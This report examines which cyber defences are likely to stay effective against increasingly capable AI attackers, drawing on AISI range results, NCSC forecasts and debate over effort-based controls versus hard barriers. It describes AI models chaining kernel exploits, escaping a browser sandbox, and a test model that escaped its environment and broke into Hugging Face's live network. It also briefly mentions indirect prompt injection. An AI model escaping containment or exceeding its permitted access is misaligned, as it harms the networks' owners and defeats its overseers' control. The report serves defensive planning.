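# Preparing cyber defences for uncertain future AI capabilities: which near-term measures carry over and which do not

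## What cyber defences do, and what is unknown about future AI attackers

Cyber defence protects computers, networks and the data on them from intruders through many separate controls. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a software patch, a login rule or an alarm. Most controls in use today date from a time when every attacker was a human with limited hours and patience. AI models can now carry out much of an attack themselves, and they improve from month to month. Organisations buy equipment and train staff for years ahead, so they need to know which controls will carry over, meaning which will keep most of their protective value against attackers much more capable than those the designers had in mind.

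### An ordinary intrusion, step by step

An intrusion takes several steps, and most controls act on one or two of them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's study of AI models as attackers, divides an intrusion into reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective. For example, suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a furniture maker with four hundred employees by encrypting its files and selling it the key.

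The group starts by scanning the company's internet addresses and finds a website, a mail server and a gateway through which staff log in from home. These systems and the employees, some of whom will open messages from strangers, make up the company's attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to misuse. The control at this step is to shrink that surface, for instance by switching off an unused test server.

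The gateway's software has a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a mistake in code or configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix for it. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first use it. Once the maker issues a patch, the flaw counts as a known flaw, and attackers have to look for systems whose owners have not installed the patch. These definitions follow the glossary of *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The NCSC wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack, called the time to exploit, had already shrunk to days. The furniture maker is three weeks late installing its patch, which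 gives the group time to get in through the flaw.

If the company had patched in time, the group could have tried phishing, which means sending a message that tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake login page. The usual defence is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, so the password alone doesn't open the account.

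Once inside, the intruders install a small program that survives a restart, so that they keep their access. Monitoring can detect them at this stage or any later one. Software on the machines and the network records activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A person or another program then has to respond, perhaps by disconnecting the machine.

The gateway's memory also holds the password of an administrator who logged in last week. Passwords and other proofs of identity are called credentials, and an intruder with a valid one looks much like a member of staff. What the group can do with the password depends on how well the organisation has applied least privilege, the rule that each person, program or device has only the access its task needs. If the account opened only the gateway, the group could go no further. But it opens almost everything, so the group has gained an administrator's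 powers, which is called privilege escalation.

The group moves from the gateway to a file server, and then to the machine that controls who can log in where. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The defence against it is segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. For example, the office computers cannot reach the machines that run the saws. On the last night, the group copies out the customer files and encrypts everything it can find. The company now relies on recovery, which means having backups that the intruders could not reach and a rehearsed plan for rebuilding from them.

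Real cases look much like this one. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's annual report for 2026 describes even state-linked groups as often getting in through internet-facing applications and flaws that the victims had not patched in time.

### How fast AI attack ability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their cyberattack skills since 2023. One of its measures is the time horizon, the estimated length of task that a model completes in 80 per cent of attempts. AISI uses a fixed set of narrow tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a web application, and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

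In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

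These estimates are less precise than the decimal point suggests. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which AISI imposes to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon, because the test has too few hard tasks. However, the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply 4.2 months.

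AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it tests attackers. The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

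These runs start at the point where, in the furniture maker example, the attacker has already compromised the gateway, and the model carries out the remaining steps. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for triggering an alarm. The results are good evidence that a model can link the later steps of an intrusion without help, but weak evidence of how far it would get in an actively defended network.

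The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year, which turned out largely right. This supports the Forum's view for software engineering, but less so for cyber attacks, where the next two models exceeded the trend AISI had fitted to its own attack tasks.

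### What remains unknown about the attacker

AI attackers could become more capable in several ways, and a control that works against one kind of improvement may fail against another, so it helps to consider each separately.

Testers measure skill the most, and it is uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 85 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent at evasion, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed to break into fully hardened targets. Nobody knows whether skill at evasion will stay flat or jump with the next model.

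An AI attacker's speed is harder to estimate. AISI plots progress on its cyber ranges against tokens used, which gives little indication of how many minutes a defender would have between the first alarm and the last step of the attack.

The cost of an attempt is already low. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a range at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest of these was also the weakest on The Last Ones, so the prices are not for equal performance. Still, at these prices a criminal group can afford to try many companies, including those too small to have justified a week of a skilled person's time. It is not known whether the number of attacks will rise to match. Martin reported in November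 2026 that vendors were finding flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

The threat from future AI also depends on who has access to it. The developers of the best models keep the parameters private, so they can monitor users and block them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, and its release is irreversible. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which compared models on an index that combines several cyber tests, although Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the index's scores rest on only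 a few tests. The gap has since broadly held, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model performs about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a shorter lag on general ability, 93 days at the start of December, but the cyber figure is the relevant one for an attacker.

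So a defender who learns of a new attack ability in a closed model has about half a year before people outside any developer's control can use it. But this lag is an average over tests, and what an attacker can do also depends on the software around the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their performance in a real network and placed Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth, but that adding a cheap piece of attack software changed the ranking. Ranking models without such software can therefore understate what their users can do.

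The last unknown is whether new kinds of attack will appear. There is little sign of them so far. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses at scale. Two developments are less familiar. Companies are connecting AI systems to their own data and machinery, and attackers can hide instructions in text those systems read, which is called indirect prompt injection. And in tests for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model came across progress another model had made on the same target and built on it, which saved time and money. A system only partly repaired after an attack may therefore be easier to attack again than its owner thinks.

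### The forecasting record, and why the uncertainty is deep

Since January 2024, the NCSC has published forecasts of AI's effect on cyber threats that are specific enough to check. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rated how much AI would help attackers at each step of an intrusion over the next two years. It predicted clear gains in phishing and data theft. For lateral movement, it predicted minimal help for skilled groups and none for novices. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. All of these predictions assumed no significant breakthrough in AI.

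The prediction about phishing held up, and by May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI for it. Within the two years, however, events overtook the prediction about lateral movement. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported what Booz Allen describes as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The AI presumably handled lateral movement too.

In its second forecast, of May 2025, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. Fourteen months later, an OpenAI model under test found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had acted inside both companies' networks. No criminal or spy directed the attack, so one can argue that the forecast still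 holds for hostile groups. But it was wrong about what the technology could do, and the attack came months before the forecast period ended, or more than a year before if "to 2027" includes that year.

One such miss does not make the NCSC a poor forecaster. On the scale that British government analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, so such events should happen fairly often. In the same document, the NCSC warned that "technical surprise is likely" and correctly predicted that AI would mostly improve existing techniques. But it should worry planners that both errors went in the same direction and concerned how much of an intrusion AI could carry out by itself.

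The NCSC's current assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. The agency considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then, and it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations, Martin reports. It also expects attackers to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale, Horne said in a speech covered by RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency still believes that defenders hold the structural advantage, because they own the environment and can change it, but adds that they could fail to use that advantage. Less than a month after announcing these judgements, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, prompted by the news that two models had solved Zero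 Energy, AISI's hardest range.

Planning against AI attackers involves deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the future works or how likely its outcomes are. By contrast, a company that runs ten thousand hard disks does not know which will fail this year, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can buy enough spares. Suppose that in November 2025 a company had used AISI's doubling time of 8 months for a two-year plan. It would have expected a model's horizon to grow from one hour to 8 hours. With AISI's February 2026 figure of 4.7 months, it would have expected about 34 hours, roughly four times as long. AISI used the same method for both figures, and the next models exceeded both trends. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction.

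Better measurement would narrow that gap, but it would not show how ability on an undefended test range translates into success against a defended company, or how many people will want to use that ability. Experts also disagree about whether the spring of 2026 broke the trend or continued it, so they differ on how capabilities develop as well as on specific estimates. Methods exist for choosing among controls without agreed probabilities, but they require some account of how each control performs as attackers improve, and there are several incompatible views on that.

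## The view that standard security practice carries over

National cyber agencies and many practitioners believe that the best preparation for more capable AI attackers is work organisations should have done already, such as patching, limiting access and rehearsing recovery. Britain's NCSC takes this view, as do its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. So do the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that publishes a widely used list of controls, and TrustedSec, a firm that companies hire to break into their own networks. Their case consists of three arguments, none of which depends on the others.

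### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

One argument for this view rests on the AI-assisted attacks seen so far. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and run an attack with ordinary hacking tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks made attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency judged that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

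Accidents during testing also support this view. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. *The robot did it*, by the security training company Immersive Labs, makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in. It says the intruding model got from a data-processing machine to the live systems through one proxy and some credentials with too much access, which investigators a decade ago would have called a failure of fundamentals. This is a fair description of the movement inside the network, which least privilege would have limited, but it fits the whole incident less well because the model also found new flaws.

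In the Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI*, Tony Sager expects that the flaws AI discovers will fall overwhelmingly into classes that existing guidance covers. He argues that even before a patch exists, good configuration, segmentation and monitoring will block or limit most realistic attacks.

Knowing the class of a flaw helps a defender limit the damage but does not reveal where the flaw is, as a 2026 case shows. Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave four AI agents the source code of WordPress, website software with about half a billion installations. He told them to find a way for someone without a login to run code on a typical site. The agents found a mistake in how WordPress handles batches of requests, which let them skip a check and insert their own commands into a database query. Several hours later they had administrator access. Inserting commands into a database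 query is one of the oldest classes of attack, yet this flaw had gone unnoticed in one of the world's most closely examined programs. Even fully patched sites were vulnerable until WordPress issued a fix.

The lack of new methods in the NCSC's observations is also weak evidence of what attackers would do if most organisations fixed the basics, because attackers have no reason to use a sophisticated method while exposed keys still work. The agency warns that today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and that later ones may not be.

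### A blocked connection stays blocked

Another argument rests on how controls work rather than on the record of past attacks. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, named after a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls, argues that a technical control limits what an attacker can do, however clever the attacker is. If the furniture maker's network has no route from the office computers to the saws, an attacker cannot create one just by planning better.

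The same goes for logging in with a physical security key. The key signs a challenge tied to the genuine website's address, so an attacker's fake login page receives nothing usable, however convincing the message that led the employee there. But training employees to spot suspicious messages relies on human judgement, and TrustedSec expects it to become less effective as attackers write better.

A flaw's danger depends on whether an attacker can reach it. TrustedSec suggests asking where an attacker could reach the flaw from, whether it exists in a common configuration, whether its preconditions are realistic, and whether exploiting it achieves anything more useful than a crash. The WordPress flaw was dangerous by all four measures. The same flaw in a payroll system on an internal network would be much less useful to an attacker, who would first need a foothold in the network and a route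 to the system.

This argument is stronger than the one from past attacks, but it assumes that the block is in place and that the product enforcing it has no exploitable flaw. TrustedSec accepts that attackers can now study the rules and exceptions inside defensive products, which makes those products part of the attack surface.

### Value even if AI progress slows

The remaining argument for planning around standard practice is that it would help even if AI progress stalled. A company that had switched off its unused servers would still benefit, because human criminals look for them too. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that had measured the effect of security controls. Managing the attack surface consistently had the largest effect, followed by the speed of patching. These results predate capable AI attackers, so both measures had already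 proved effective against people.

However, the argument is stronger for basic security practices at their traditional pace than at the faster pace agencies now recommend. To patch within hours, a company needs staff on call and has less time to check whether a patch breaks something. If AI progress slowed, some of that spending would have brought little benefit. A measure can also be worthwhile in every plausible future and still be too weak for the worst of them.

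### What each body recommends, and what changed in 2026

The recommendations overlap heavily, though their order differs. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published on 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies list five actions for leaders. The NCSC set three priorities for technical teams on 1 December, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports in order. Sager frames his advice as five questions for leaders, restated here as tasks.

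| Order | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | NCSC, as reported by KBY Technologies | Center for Internet Security | TrustedSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce the attack surface | Remove internet access from anything that does not need it; maintain and monitor the rest | Know what you must protect | Know what outsiders can reach without a login |
| 2 | Speed up patching | Replace or take offline internet-facing systems you cannot scan, patch or monitor | Apply the fundamentals consistently | Patch according to how exploitable a flaw is, not one severity score |
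| 3 | Deal with systems their makers no longer support | Strengthen the rest: passkeys, tested backups, rehearsed response | See problems early | Limit what one foothold can reach |
| 4 | Strengthen login and access rules | | Settle roles and authority for incidents | Use logins that resist phishing |
| 5 | Prepare for incidents and assume some will succeed | | Learn from partners | Enforce controls that work even if the attacker knows how you detect attacks |

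Two of the bodies also endorse measures outside these lists. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies want software makers to build security in from the start and urge organisations to use AI in their own defence. Sager points to the Cloud Security Alliance's core recommendations, which are accurate inventories, secure configurations, segmentation and continuous patching.

The advice became more demanding during 2026 but covered the same subjects. In May, NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* told organisations to expect a flood of patches for weaknesses that had built up over decades. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said the actions they recommended are "not new, but are now urgent" and spoke of a timescale of months rather than years. They called for faster patching but set no deadline, and they asked leaders to question whether each system needed to be exposed.

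In December, after two models had solved the Zero Energy range, the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". It suggested moving many of these systems behind a corporate gateway or a login service. It advised organisations that cannot patch or monitor an exposed system to assume that intruders may already be inside. KBY Technologies reports that the agency also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

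The NCSC presents all this as familiar advice, but it applies a stricter standard to familiar subjects. If the furniture maker had patched its gateway within three days, it could reasonably have claimed to be following the June statement, but it would have missed the December target. Organisations still need to patch, but a process designed for the old pace may no longer be fast enough.

### The network almost nobody has

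All three arguments assume that an organisation applies the basics, but few apply them everywhere. TrustedSec raises this objection to its own case, writing that "almost nobody has one clean wall". Most companies have fifteen years of overlapping products, old exceptions and half-finished installations. One department enforces a rule while another only records violations. AI makes it easy to keep searching for gaps between controls.

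Security measures that cover almost all of a company's systems can protect it much less against AI agents than against people. Suppose a company requires security keys on 195 of its 200 servers but has forgotten the other five. A human intruder who tries ten servers at random and gives up has about a 23 per cent chance of hitting one of the five. An AI agent that tries all 200 is certain to hit one. If the company fixes three of the five, the human's chance falls to about 10 per cent, but the agent still gets in. Most real networks are less exposed than this one, because limits on repeated attempts can stop a search early and a forgotten server may not give access to anything else.

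Some evidence shows how partial coverage is. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, updates, access control and protection against malware. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 53 organisations that lacked this certificate but held one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but these organisations had already paid to have their security assessed. According to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*, 27,027 organisations held a certificate from the year to May 2023, in a country with well over a million employers. Many others may have the controls without the certificate, so this figure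 is better evidence of how few have had their controls checked than of how few have them.

The agencies accept the premise and treat it as a reason to act. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say that having controls is not enough, and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* calls effective controls the best line of defence and asks organisations to check that theirs are still fit for purpose. The British NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for the longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find, and calls for urgent investment.

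That advice is sensible, but it does not fully answer the objection. It supports the claim that the basics would work if organisations applied them fully, but not the stronger claim that organisations following ordinary practice are safe, which the NCSC does not make. In December it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those below the standard of Cyber Essentials or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Good practice also does not guarantee safety on an undefended network, since Zero Energy followed many recommended practices.

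TrustedSec advises a company that cannot clean up fifteen years of exceptions to its security rules at once to start with the systems outsiders can reach and those where a break-in would do most damage, and to enforce the rules there without exceptions. The company should also check which controls stopped the attacks it has blocked. If one product stopped nearly all of them, the company has less depth of defence than the number of security products it has bought would suggest.

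### Whether baseline controls reduce incidents

Insurance claims are the best available evidence of whether basic security measures work in imperfect companies. DSIT cites an NCSC figure that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* now put the reduction at 92 per cent. DSIT acknowledges that certified organisations may be more inclined towards security anyway, which could explain part of the difference. However, the two groups would have to differ greatly in that respect to account for a gap this large.

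Comparisons of individual controls are less stable. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, found that organisations with automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems by default, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. This was by far the largest difference for any control in the study. The broker's analysts matched claims with questionnaires that organisations had filled in about themselves, so any company that overstated its controls would have made the result less accurate. Hardening was not among the top four controls in the broker's next ranking, summarised in TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). Those were, in order, software that detects attacks on individual machines, logging, staff awareness and incident planning. The two reports may group controls differently, but such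 a list is still a poor basis for choosing between two sensible measures.

The insurer Coalition draws a gloomier conclusion from its own claims. Its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more tools and spending have not made businesses safer, since businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago. But the threat may also have grown in that time, and incidents might have risen further without the spending. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple correlations between security and incidents can be spurious. For example, a bank buys more security than a bakery and also attracts more attackers, so security can appear to cause attacks. Coalition's figure is therefore a reason to doubt that spending alone makes businesses safer, but it is not evidence that basic security practices fail.

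These data cover some attackers much better than others. DSIT describes Cyber Essentials as protection against the most common internet attacks, including those by people with limited expertise who use readily available tools. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), a study of real incidents including ransomware, found that stopping some ordinary criminal attacks required backups and encryption as well as the five areas. Claims data are weaker still on espionage, because a victim who never notices a theft does not file a claim. The 2022 figures also predate AI that can run an intrusion by itself.

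Insurance claims also show criminals changing their route when one becomes harder. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that none of the ransomware claims the insurer At-Bay received in 2025 began with email, while 87 per cent began with remote access services. It credits better email filtering for the shift. Something similar may explain part of the gap between certified and uncertified companies, if criminals who met resistance at one company tried the next. That part of certification's benefit would shrink as AI made it easier to keep attacking both.

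## The view that only controls which block an attack outright will last

Criminals who move on when a company resists do so because of the effort an attack would take. Some security researchers expect that effort will soon deter very few attackers, because an AI agent does not get bored and is cheap to run. They distinguish effort-based controls, which make an attack slow, tedious or expensive but not impossible, from hard barriers, which remove a route of attack altogether as long as their stated assumptions hold. Making visitors to a login page wait a minute between guesses is an effort-based control, while taking the page off the internet is a hard barrier against anyone guessing from outside. On this view, a company should expect only its hard barriers to carry over.

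### From Linux exploits to a general rule

The distinction became prominent in April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's model attacked real software. One target was the Linux kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on the machine may do. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. The researchers attributed this to the kernel's layers of defence.

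The model did much better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. It produced nearly a dozen exploits that each chained two to four flaws to gain full control. Chaining is necessary because Linux places the kernel at a random location in memory, a defence known as KASLR, so an attacker with a flaw that allows writing to memory does not know where to write. The model therefore used one flaw to read memory and learn the location, and another to make the change. Anthropic reports that the model built one such chain from flaws that already had patches in under a day and for under $2,000.

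Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker, since models get through tedious steps quickly. They were writing about protections inside software, but three days later Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) applied the idea to whole company networks. Its examples of friction were extra hops between machines, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message. Against an attacker with unlimited patience, it recommended credentials tied to a physical device, access tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist". Anthropic based its priorities on what its staff had seen hold and degrade, but it gave no measurements for individual controls.

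In May, Anthropic phrased the distinction as a question for designers, quoted in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?"

### Fifty tries at a one-in-ten step

Suppose one step of an attack succeeds one time in ten. The chance that fifty independent tries all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so the attacker has about a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through. At ten minutes a try, fifty tries would take a person more than eight hours, and many people would give up, but an AI agent can keep going. If the route does not exist, every try will fail, however many the attacker makes.

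The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that nobody interferes. Lockouts and alarms both break this assumption. If the system blocks the attacker after five tries, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 41 per cent. If instead each failed try has a one-in-five chance of alerting someone who then removes the attacker for good, even an attacker willing to try forever gets through only 36 per cent of the time.

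Failures can also share a cause. The step may succeed one time in ten because one company in ten runs a vulnerable version of some program. Trying fifty times against the same company is then no more effective than trying once, because its version either has the flaw or doesn't. But an attacker who tries fifty different companies will almost certainly find a vulnerable one.

Besides patiently making more tries, a more capable AI attacker can raise the chance that each try succeeds. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get just one attempt with a real exploit, which makes reliability critical. For one browser flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. If the one-in-ten step became a one-in-two step, the lockout after five tries would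 still let the attacker through 97 per cent of the time.

### The "Core Collapse" model

The most developed case for hard barriers comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In a February essay, *Core Collapse*, Mogull (2026) argued that defenders should stop trying to "out-detect and out-respond" attacks at AI speed and instead build firm boundaries into their systems. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) turned the argument into a mathematical model.

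In the model, an attacker can take any of several routes to a target, and each route has several layers of defence. If b is the chance of getting past a layer, the chance of a breach is

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over routes (1 − ∏ over layers b)

where ∏ means multiplying across the set. The attacker has to pass every layer on a route, which helps the defender, but needs only one route to work. With three layers that each fail one time in ten, a route succeeds one time in a thousand. With a hundred such routes, the chance of a breach rises to 9.5 per cent.

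The least protected route into a company usually accounts for most of its risk. In one of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples, a direct attack on a company's database succeeds once in a billion tries, while phishing a developer on a personal computer succeeds about once in 2,200. Making the direct attack a thousand times less likely to succeed would barely change the company's overall risk.

The paper therefore recommends removing routes, which a defender can do by retiring systems or dividing the network. If 200 servers can all connect to each other, there are 39,800 one-way connections between them. Dividing them into ten zones of twenty, with one permitted connection in each direction between any two zones, leaves 3,890. The paper also recommends moving systems to a provider with better security, although this shifts the risk to that provider and makes the company dependent on it.

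The formula alone does not show that removing routes is better than strengthening layers. In the example with a hundred routes, removing half of them lowers the chance of a breach from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, while halving the failure rate of every layer lowers it to 1.2 per cent. The case for removal depends on the further claim that layers will weaken as attackers improve, while removed routes will stay closed. Suppose a stronger attacker passes each layer half the time. With a hundred routes, a breach is practically certain. With five routes, the chance is 49 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the weaker attacker. Removing most routes therefore helps a great deal against today's attackers but much less against far better ones, unless the layers on the remaining routes also hold.

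All these probabilities are illustrative. The Cloud Security Alliance compares its model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilisations from inputs nobody can measure well. It also notes that layers are not fully independent. If all three layers on a route trust the same administrator's password, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of stealing it, an attack by that route succeeds at least one time in ten, rather than the one in a thousand expected if the layers were independent.

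The paper ranks faster patching alongside removing routes, as work for different teams to do in parallel. It estimates that attackers start using a critical flaw within one to seven days, while a company with its own data centre takes about 60 days to deploy the fix. Cutting that delay to one day might, it says, prevent more breaches than any new technology. But it warns that "faster patching just helps you lose more slowly" without boundaries.

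### Sorting common controls

Few common controls fall entirely on one side of the distinction, because most of them close one route and leave another open.

| Control | Against unlimited tries | Another way past it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscurity, such as an unusual port number | Fails once the attacker has tried every port | Any leak of the hidden detail | Effort-based |
| Complex passwords | Hold if long and random, fail if short | Phishing or theft | Mixed |
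| Rate limits | Delay guessing; hold only if the possibilities are too many to try | Spreading tries over many addresses or accounts | Mostly effort-based |
| Memory protections | Depends on the protection | Further flaws, or techniques it does not cover | Mixed |
| Hardware keys | Hold | A stolen session, or account recovery by a weaker method | Hard barrier against phishing |
| Physical disconnection | Holds | Memory sticks, technicians' laptops, forgotten links | Hard barrier against remote attack |

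Passwords show that a control can stop an attack by making it take enough work. A computer that tests a trillion guesses a second against a stolen password file can try every eight-character password in under two hours. A password of sixteen random characters would take it more than a trillion years, and cryptography relies on similarly large numbers. However, a long password doesn't help if an intruder finds it in a gateway's memory, as in the furniture maker example.

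How much a rate limit helps depends on what it protects. At ten guesses an hour, an attacker can try every four-digit PIN in about six weeks, which may be too slow for someone guessing by hand but practical for someone running an unattended program. Locking the account after repeated failures makes the limit much stronger, although an attacker could then lock out the staff on purpose.

A capable attacker may also find a way around tedious steps. In one attack on the FreeBSD operating system, Mythos Preview needed a value that depended on the server's identity number and the time it had started. Guessing it could have taken up to about 4.3 billion tries. Carlini and colleagues report that the model instead found another request that made the server reveal its identity number and approximate start time to anyone who asked, which left only a few guesses.

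Memory protections are the hardest to classify. Carlini and colleagues name KASLR as a hard barrier, along with W^X, a rule that memory can hold either changeable data or runnable code but not both. KASLR relies on keeping the kernel's location in memory secret, but their own model repeatedly found it. In one case the kernel disclosed an address by design. W^X stops an attacker from running newly written code, but in the FreeBSD attack the model built its exploit from fragments of code already in the kernel, which W^X allows.

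Newer protections have also failed in some tests. The V8 sandbox is meant to limit the damage from flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Cheng and colleagues gave several models 41 known flaws in that component, and Mythos Preview used more than half of them to escape the sandbox. In May, researchers announced an exploit for Apple's M5 chips that worked despite Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware protection against this kind of attack. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes them as saying that Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit.

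Memory protections still have some value despite these results. In Anthropic's Linux tests, the kernel's combined layers stopped every remote attack, even though the model got past some of the same layers from inside the machine. But those tests date from April, and more capable models have appeared since.

Experts also disagree about how to classify some controls. The Cloud Security Alliance treats a rule that stops office computers from connecting to a database as removing a route. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists network segmentation and regular credential changes as friction. Both can be right, because segmentation can either block every connection between two zones, which removes the direct route, or send traffic through an extra machine, which adds a hop. Expiring tokens are also hard to classify. A stolen token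 that lasts ten minutes is useless to an attacker who needs an hour, but an AI agent may need only one minute.

### When barriers fail and effort still helps

One objection is that many barriers block an attack outright only if they are configured correctly. FreeBSD has a defence that detects when an attacker has overrun a block of memory, but the setting its developers used applied it only to functions that handled text characters. The vulnerable function stored its data as integers, so it had no protection. Carlini and colleagues note that someone reading the code might have judged the flaw impossible to exploit. On a company network, removing a connection may leave another route to the same data through a cloud account with permission to read it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that rules gradually acquire exceptions if nobody keeps checking them, until the route they were supposed to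 remove is only harder to use.

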